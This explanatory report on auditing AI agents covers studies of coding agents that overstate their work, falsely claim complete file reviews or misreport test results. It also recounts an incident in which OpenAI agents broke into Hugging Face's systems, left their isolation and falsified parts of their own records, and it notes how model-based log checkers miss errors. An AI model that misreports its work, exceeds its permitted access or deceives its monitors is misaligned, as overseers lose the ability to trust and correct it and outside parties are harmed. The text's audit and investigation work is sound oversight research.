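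The 80.4% includes some reports that contain no false statement. In one of them, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its text. Counting only false claims of a complete review gives 52.8% of the incomplete runs. The choice of measure matters most for Grok-4.6, which rarely made an explicit false claim (9.8%) but often didn't mention the gap (65.9%).

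The researchers counted a file as read if a tool result contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Of the runs that opened every file by this lenient measure, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. So 67.9% is a low estimate of how often agents fail to read everything in full.

A model, Claude Opus 4.8, did part of the scoring. It read the delivered report and the list of unread files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed a complete review. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only omitted the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4%. Repeating the judgments tests only the model's consistency, so it would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

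The list of unread files comes from the harness's transcript, to which the researchers added the records of subagents, so it may have the gaps this report has already described in such logs. If a harness gave the model a file without logging the text, an honest agent would look dishonest. Missing log entries could affect runs with only one or two unread files, but it is hard to see how they could explain a log that shows only one file out of 240. A copy of the traffic between the harness and the model would remove the doubt.

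Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Unread text explains most of the difference, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim itself didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they warned their readers that the work was unfinished.

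Having several agents share the reading helps with coverage. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six of the models to use subagents or forbade it. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. A user who learns that a review was incomplete should be even more suspicious of its report if subagents were used.

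The results may not apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to read 12 files will probably make false claims less often than one asked to read 519.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied reports that developers received from coding agents in their ordinary work. They sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions whose developers agreed to share their logs, and took one report from each where they could. One researcher compared each report with the log up to that point, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports that described work, 162 (37.2%) had at least one claim that the log contradicted or could not establish. Fifty-seven reports had three or more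 such claims.

The researchers separately studied 339 false claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Others misreported an observation (13.3%), gave a wrong technical explanation (12.4%) or credited evidence to the wrong thing (8.3%), with some claims falling into two groups. Agents that made false claims had often done real work. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another shortened a code checker's output to a line stating that the checker had processed 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the checker had run, but not whether it had found errors.

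These proportions leave out errors that no user noticed. The same limit applies to a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. After a second check by the model, 16,118 episodes remained, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Agents had misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes. This is a share of the visible disputes, not of all sessions.

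Tang and colleagues also found that false reports made up a growing share of disputes between February 2025 and April 2026, although disputes became rarer overall. When they analysed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant. False reports made up 26.7% of disputes with command-line agents, compared with 20.4% for code-editor agents. Command-line agents also became more common in the later months, so the shift towards them may explain part of the trend.

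Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked instead how much of an agent's work a reader can learn from its report. For 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. They also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The model's list scored 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

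The 9.4% figure is low partly because each claim could match at most one action. "I read all 12 files" would count as covering one file. A typical report made four claims about 59 actions, so it could not cover more than about 7% of them. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much agents conceal.

When an agent did what it had planned, its report resembled the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and it covered only sessions in which the agent stated a plan. Still, it suggests checking first for planned steps that the agent skipped. For example, if the plan included a final test run and the log shows that the agent skipped it, the examiner should check whether the report mentions one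 anyway.

The three studies do not independently confirm one another, because they all draw on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 claims by starting from Tang and colleagues' annotations. SWE-chat consists of volunteers' public projects, which may differ from a company's private work in ways that affect all three studies.

Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though a sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13%. An examiner with limited time can still reasonably start with the claims of success.

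### Using a model to check the claims

Checking every claim by hand takes time, so both Yang and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to automate it, with very different results.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims, checks them for the four kinds of error the researchers had found, and returns a verdict with evidence for each claim. The researchers compared it with GPT-6 Astra given the same material and a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

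| Result on 2,356 claims in 409 reports | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unflagged claims that were in fact unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Combined score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The combined score averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, so a tool can't score well by calling everything faithful. The 3.3% figure is for a single claim, and reports in this sample averaged nearly six, so a report with no alarms is somewhat more likely than that to contain a false claim. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. Some alarms reflect a stricter standard of evidence than the researchers used. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.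 The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported a claim whenever their matching rules couldn't. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model's verdicts matched theirs on 55. It marked 66 as supported and they marked 36, so its mistakes mostly favoured the agent. They therefore drew no conclusions from the overall rate of unsupported claims that the model found.

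The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, instructions and samples. But they give an examiner good reason to check a sample of any automatic checker's verdicts by hand, especially when it accepts a claim. Both checkers compare the report with the log, so neither would find a false claim if the log had the same error.

### Whether only the result matters

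Someone who used an agent to repair a program might not care whether it read nine files or 12. If a rerun shows that the tests pass and the dates stay correct, the repair is good, and a false sentence in the report has done no harm. Tang and colleagues provide some support for this view, since in 90.5% of their episodes the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust without damaging anything.

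For a claim such as "The bug is fixed", testing the result is better than examining the process. Auditors do the same when they confirm a balance with the bank instead of studying how the company records its cash. If a test of the result takes little effort and covers everything that matters, the examiner can skip checking most of the other claims.

The argument fails for reviews, where the report is the result. A security audit that lists no problems looks the same whether the agent read all the files or only some of them. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 reported that it had read the full source code of a billing service, but it had opened 41 of the 100 files and found none of the four planted defects. The user could test this result only by doing the review again. Much audit work is similar. For example, a search that finds no unrecorded debts is good evidence only if the search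 was thorough.

A test of the result also covers only what it was designed to check. The 225 passing tests did not check where the agent had sent the changes. In the trials with planted code, a check of the finished folder could have found nothing wrong after the agent had removed the marker. An agent may also leak a password or email the wrong person and still produce the requested result.

The low rate of damage isn't a reason to stop checking either, because developers were checking in those sessions, and nobody is watching an invoice agent that runs overnight. Tang and colleagues could see how a problem ended in only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91.5% of those the agent corrected it after the developer objected.

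Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately, since an agent can do good work and describe it wrongly, or fail and report the failure accurately. They also warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent could then score well by writing almost nothing. They suggest comparing an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one about the same work. Only the score for the report should differ among the three.

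### What an agent's stated reasons can support

Agent reports also contain reasons. The invoice agent might write, "I held this invoice because it has no purchase order number." The examiner can check the hold against the log and the missing number against the file. But "because" is a claim about how the model reached its decision, and no log entry records that directly.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes two runs of an agent that investigates database faults. In both, the agent checks whether a server is accepting connections. In one run it is working through every layer of the system in order, and in the other it is following a clue in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so the log cannot show which reason applied. The agent may not state its reason, or may produce a plausible one afterwards.

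The paper proposes that agents record their intentions and conclusions in fixed fields as they work. The agent would still write those fields, as the paper acknowledges, and could fill them with explanations that sound sensible but mean little. The paper compares the fields to case notes, which doctors write about their own work and which are still useful for audits. Programs that intercept the tool calls can check what the agent did, but not its reasons for doing it.

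An examiner can still make limited use of a stated reason:

- Its facts may be false. If the held invoice does have an order number, the explanation is wrong whatever went on in the model.
- Its consequences can be tested. An agent that reports ruling out a network fault should have run a network check.
- It can be tried out. The examiner can give a test copy of the agent the same invoice with an order number added. If the agent keeps holding it in repeated runs, the missing number was probably not the whole reason.

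The third test is the most informative, but it shows how the agent behaves in the test copy now, not why it held a particular invoice in March. The model or its instructions may have changed since. Even if the agent releases the invoice once the number is added, other factors, such as an amount just below its payment limit, may also have contributed to the hold.

Stated reasons can also be evidence against a final report. In the trials with planted code, the agents expressed awareness of a risk in the log in 46 of the 62 cases, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem. An examiner can use this evidence without knowing what the model understood, because a warning that appears in the log but not in the report is a finding about the report's completeness.

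A company that needs assurance about its agent's decisions is better off making claims about what the agent does and under what conditions. For example, an examiner can test the claim "The agent holds every invoice that has no order number" against the invoice files and the bank's payments, without relying on the model's explanations.

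## How many entries to test, and who chooses them

To test a claim such as "The agent holds every invoice that has no order number", an examiner has to choose which invoices to check. If the wholesaler's agent makes 212 payments a day for 250 working days, the year's log covers 53,000 payments, more than anyone will compare with the invoices by hand.

### All items, specific items or a sample

Under paragraph .22 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, the auditor can select all the items, select specific items or draw a sample. The auditor has to judge which method, or which mixture of them, will give enough evidence.

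Testing everything makes sense when there are only a few large items, or when a computer can do the test effectively. Auditors can also test every item in one part of the population, such as every payment above $25,000.

An auditor who selects specific items tests all those that share some characteristic, such as being over a certain amount, looking suspicious or having a history of error. In an agent log, the obvious candidates are payments that the harness sent twice, payments made at unusual hours and payments from runs that crashed. This is often the quickest way to find problems, but under paragraph .27 the auditor can't project the results to the rest. If ten out of 40 suspicious payments are wrong, that doesn't mean a quarter of the year's payments are wrong. Likewise, if the 40 largest payments are all correct, the other 52,960 remain untested.

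Only a sample supports a conclusion about the items the auditor didn't look at. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, the sample should be representative, so every item must have a chance of being selected. The simplest way to do this with a log is to draw entries at random. For tests of controls, the standard also says that the method should ideally be able to select items from the whole period under audit, so a sample drawn entirely from October is a poor basis for a conclusion about the year.

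This is why the audited party should not choose the items. If the wholesaler picks 60 runs to show the examiner, the runs it leaves out had no chance of selection, so the examiner can't draw any conclusion about them from the 60. Even an honest manager might leave out crashed runs because their logs look untidy, and those are the runs in which harnesses tend to lose entries.

The examiner also needs a rule for logs that the wholesaler can't find. In a test of controls, the PCAOB expects the auditor to ask why an item can't be tested, and ordinarily to count it as a failure. If missing logs didn't count as failures, a company could improve its results by losing its worst logs.

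### How many entries a sample needs

Suppose that a share p of the entries in a log is wrong. An entry drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n entries drawn independently are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 58 has a 94.9% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 59 has a 95.2% chance. An examiner who wants 95% confidence therefore needs 59 entries.

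| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers and is easier to remember.

The PCAOB gives a similar example in paragraph .41, with a tolerable failure rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no failures, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. This is because, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 4.9% with no failures, 7.7% with one and 10.1% with two.

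"95% confidence" means that if 5% or more of the entries were wrong, a sample of 59 would have included an error at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 5%. The probability the examiner should assign to that also depends on what the examiner believed before the test, as with the likelihood ratios for customers' letters.

The population size hardly affects how many entries to test unless the population is very small. A log of 530,000 payments needs the same 299 entries as a log of 53,000. For one day's 212 payments, of which 11 are wrong, about 50 entries would be enough instead of 59.

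An examiner who finds no errors in a sample of 299 entries has evidence that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong, but 1% of 53,000 payments is 530. This result can't establish that a person approved every payment.

The cause of an error matters as well as the error rate. The PCAOB notes that discovering fraud ordinarily requires the auditor to think more broadly than discovering a mistake does. The examiner can count a mistyped supplier name as one error in the 299 entries, but if the harness invented an entry, the examiner has to find out how and then reconsider every test that relied on the log.

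The formula assumes that the examiner recognises each error on seeing it. If the examiner notices only half of them, a 5% error rate looks like a 2.5% rate, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 119 entries. The reader tests by Dai and colleagues showed that half is a realistic figure for someone reading a log with nothing to compare it with. A larger sample does not help if the examiner cannot recognise the error at all, as with a false tool result that looks normal in the log.

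### Entries from the same run

The formula also assumes that the entries are independent, meaning an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Entries from the same run usually aren't independent, because they share a model, a harness version, settings and a conversation. If somebody leaves a test setting on, every payment logged in that run may be false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens in 5% of runs, that every entry in those runs is wrong, and that all other entries are correct. The error rate is 5%. An examiner who checks 100 entries from each of three runs, 300 in total, has only a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding an error. Checking one entry from each of 59 runs gives a 95% chance with about a fifth as many entries.

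Real errors are rarely so concentrated. Survey statisticians measure clustering by the correlation, ρ, between the errors in two entries from the same group. A sample of n entries, with m from each group, gives about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent entries. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 entries from three runs give about as much information as 28 independent entries.

The unit the examiner counts can therefore change a result. For example, the tests by Dai and colleagues put the false alarm rate at no more than about 0.4% of model calls, but this limit assumes that calls fail independently. If the calls in a run tend to fail together, it is safer to count the 84 runs, which gives a limit of about 3.5% of runs.

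Separate runs may not be independent either. They often share a harness, so a fault in the harness affects all of them. Agents can also influence one another. During an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, the agents under investigation exchanged messages, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

The remedy is to spread the sample over many runs, days and software versions, and to group the entries by anything likely to affect their errors. The wholesaler's examiner might use a plan like this one:

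| Group | Payments | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Above $25,000 | 120 | All |
| Retried after a timeout or crash | 880 | Random sample of 299 |
| Everything else | 52,000 | Random sample of 299, each from a different run if possible |

A single sample of 299 from the whole year would include only about five retried payments, so it could easily miss a fault that affects one retry in ten. With separate samples, the examiner can estimate an error rate for each group and project it only to that group.

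### Samples for missing entries

A sample drawn from the log can't include an entry missing from it, however large or well spread the sample is. As with the wholesaler's list of invoices, a sample meant to find omitted entries has to come from a source that includes them. The PCAOB gives the same advice in paragraph .17 of AS 2315.

The examiner can draw payments at random from the bank's list and look for each one in the agent log. If 59 payments are drawn and all are in the log, the examiner has 95% confidence that the log omits fewer than 5% of the payments the bank made. To test whether the logged payments occurred, the examiner needs a second sample, drawn from the log.

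If the two records share payment numbers, a computer can match every entry and neither sample is necessary. Sampling is still useful for work that takes judgment, such as opening an invoice to see whether the agent paid for something the company ordered.

### Checking every entry by machine

Since a log is already a computer file, software or a language model could check every entry. This removes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative, which auditors call sampling risk. It leaves what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, which includes using the wrong procedure and failing to recognise a visible error. The PCAOB's standard says an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still fail to detect a material misstatement.

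Suppose the agent made 53 of the year's 53,000 payments without approval, or one in 1,000. An automated checker catches 90% of the unapproved payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| | Random sample of 299, checked by hand | Automated check of all 53,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved payments found | Probably none (26% chance of at least one) | About 48 of 53 |
| Payments wrongly flagged | Few or none | About 529 |
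| Items a person has to examine | 299 | About 577 |

The automated check is better for finding rare violations, but only about 8% of its flags are correct, so someone has to examine all of them. If nobody does, the check is much less useful than its 90% detection rate suggests.

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a related conclusion with an economic model of a regulator and a firm. In their model, partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring violations. When the regulator has too few people to review what the AI flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. This result is theoretical, but it fits the example, where cutting the false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the review from 577 items to about 101 without losing any true ones.

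The 90% is an average, so the checker could still miss every error of a particular kind. If the five missed payments all went through a script whose actions the harness doesn't log, rerunning the checker won't find them. An examiner might check a random sample of the unflagged entries by hand, but this is a weak test when violations are rare. Even if 299 unflagged payments are all correct, the other 52,000 or so could still include about 500 bad ones. Planting known violations is more informative. If the checker finds all 59 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 5% of violations like those.

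Full automated checking and sampling therefore work best together. Software checks every entry, a person reviews the entries it flags, and planted cases and small samples measure its mistakes.

### Who chose the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a shared message board. The outside investigators OpenAI let examine the incident had to rely mostly on records it supplied.

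Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their main evidence was the transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of the message board.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. Under AS 1105, these were specific items, and the organisation under investigation had picked them. This was a sensible way to find the agents involved, but the investigators couldn't project results from these transcripts to the others.

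Testing completeness requires a sample from outside the set being tested, so the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, a separate record of what the agents had done, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators at first found transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI later searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these and, allowing for matches the search had missed, estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The selected transcripts therefore left out most of the relevant activity.

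Six matches out of 15 messages is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 68%, which is why the larger sample was needed. The same 15 messages also gave either three matches or six depending on how carefully somebody searched, and a larger sample would not have fixed that error.

After the first visit, METR had sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI explained that a complete set would take substantially longer and chose to go ahead with the existing one, on the understanding that the report would describe its limits. Once the test had shown how much was missing, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, most of them new. These transcripts came from a simple search for any run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board, similar to a search the investigators had proposed. Of the 1,196 runs, 1,074 used an internal research model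 and 122 used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Together with the earlier set, there were about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators repeated the test with 100 fresh messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or the agent behind a script, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes from this that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stop before the agent did. In others, a reset of the agent's isolated computing environment erased part of the record. Seven missing actions in 100 are consistent with a true missing share of about 3% to 14%. The investigators separately estimated that resets lost 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which suggests the true share is in the lower half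 of that range.

However, an agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be missing from both the transcripts and the test, because the search selected runs that mentioned the board and the 100 messages came from the same board. The investigators knew that some agents had communicated elsewhere. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic, but those scans covered only the runs they had. A stronger check would be to draw a random sample from the tens of thousands of runs that the search left out.

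The board was not a perfect outside record. Agents wrote it, and OpenAI stored it and copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but can't rule it out.

### Times, redactions and a model reading the logs

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them. Whenever an agent saw the current time, for example in a reply from a website, the investigators used it as a fixed point, and they spaced the actions between fixed points evenly.

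They then hid about 139,000 of the known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test was large but not representative, because it covered only places where known times were close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and METR warns that errors of hours are possible near the start or end of a transcript. For a smaller check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of these times, and those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. By the formula above, ten good results are consistent with a serious error in up to about 26% of the estimates, so the small check can't make up for the large one's lack of coverage where known times were far apart.

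OpenAI also assured the investigators that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. In a financial audit, this assurance would count as inquiry and need support from other evidence. A competent redaction might leave no sign, so the investigators' own reading adds only a little support. Comparing a random sample of transcripts with the original stored copies would have tested the assurance, but the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

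The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in over 7% of the fuller set of transcripts, and they expect that they missed some cases.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. The investigators combined all three methods in AS 1105. The model made twelve passes over every transcript, each looking for one kind of behaviour. The investigators then read some of the examples it rated most important and used random samples to test completeness.

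This exposed them to the checker's own errors. The model overlooked a large amount of data while producing one early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another analysis reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's misleading description of some malicious code was deceptive. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had too little time to read much of the output from three of the twelve passes, so the backlog in the economic model can evidently arise in practice.

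GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. An auditor would see a conflict of interest if the wholesaler's own bookkeeper selected and summarised the evidence about the bookkeeper's department. The comparison is loose because copies of a model don't share memories, but they may well share blind spots. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, although OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. The investigators could avoid that problem by running such a model on OpenAI's premises, but its analysis might be weaker.

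### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics object that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how agents had learned this behaviour in training. The investigators couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. OpenAI had also invited the investigators, and might not invite them again if their report angered the company.

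METR concedes part of the last point. It knew that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

The defence is that OpenAI was under no pressure from the report's readers to reveal the gap in its first selection, yet it helped to measure the gap and then supplied most of the missing transcripts. The investigators took no payment apart from free model access, whereas companies pay their own financial auditors. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and the report opens by stating that, except where the text indicates, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Because they published their selection rules and test results, readers can judge how far to trust each finding. Without the investigation, outsiders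 would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

Both sides have a point. The completeness test is good evidence that the investigators saw most of what happened on the board between 7 and 13 July. It doesn't cover the weeks before and after, or show whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The objection about dates and questions is therefore the more serious one, because better sampling within the agreed period can't resolve it.

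Access that the developer can't narrow would answer that objection. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, defines such audits as rigorous third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information. It finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack key features that are standard in more established industries. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold up against deception. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack say they did not reach the top level, because they had no protection against a model that deliberately misled them about the logs it was reading.
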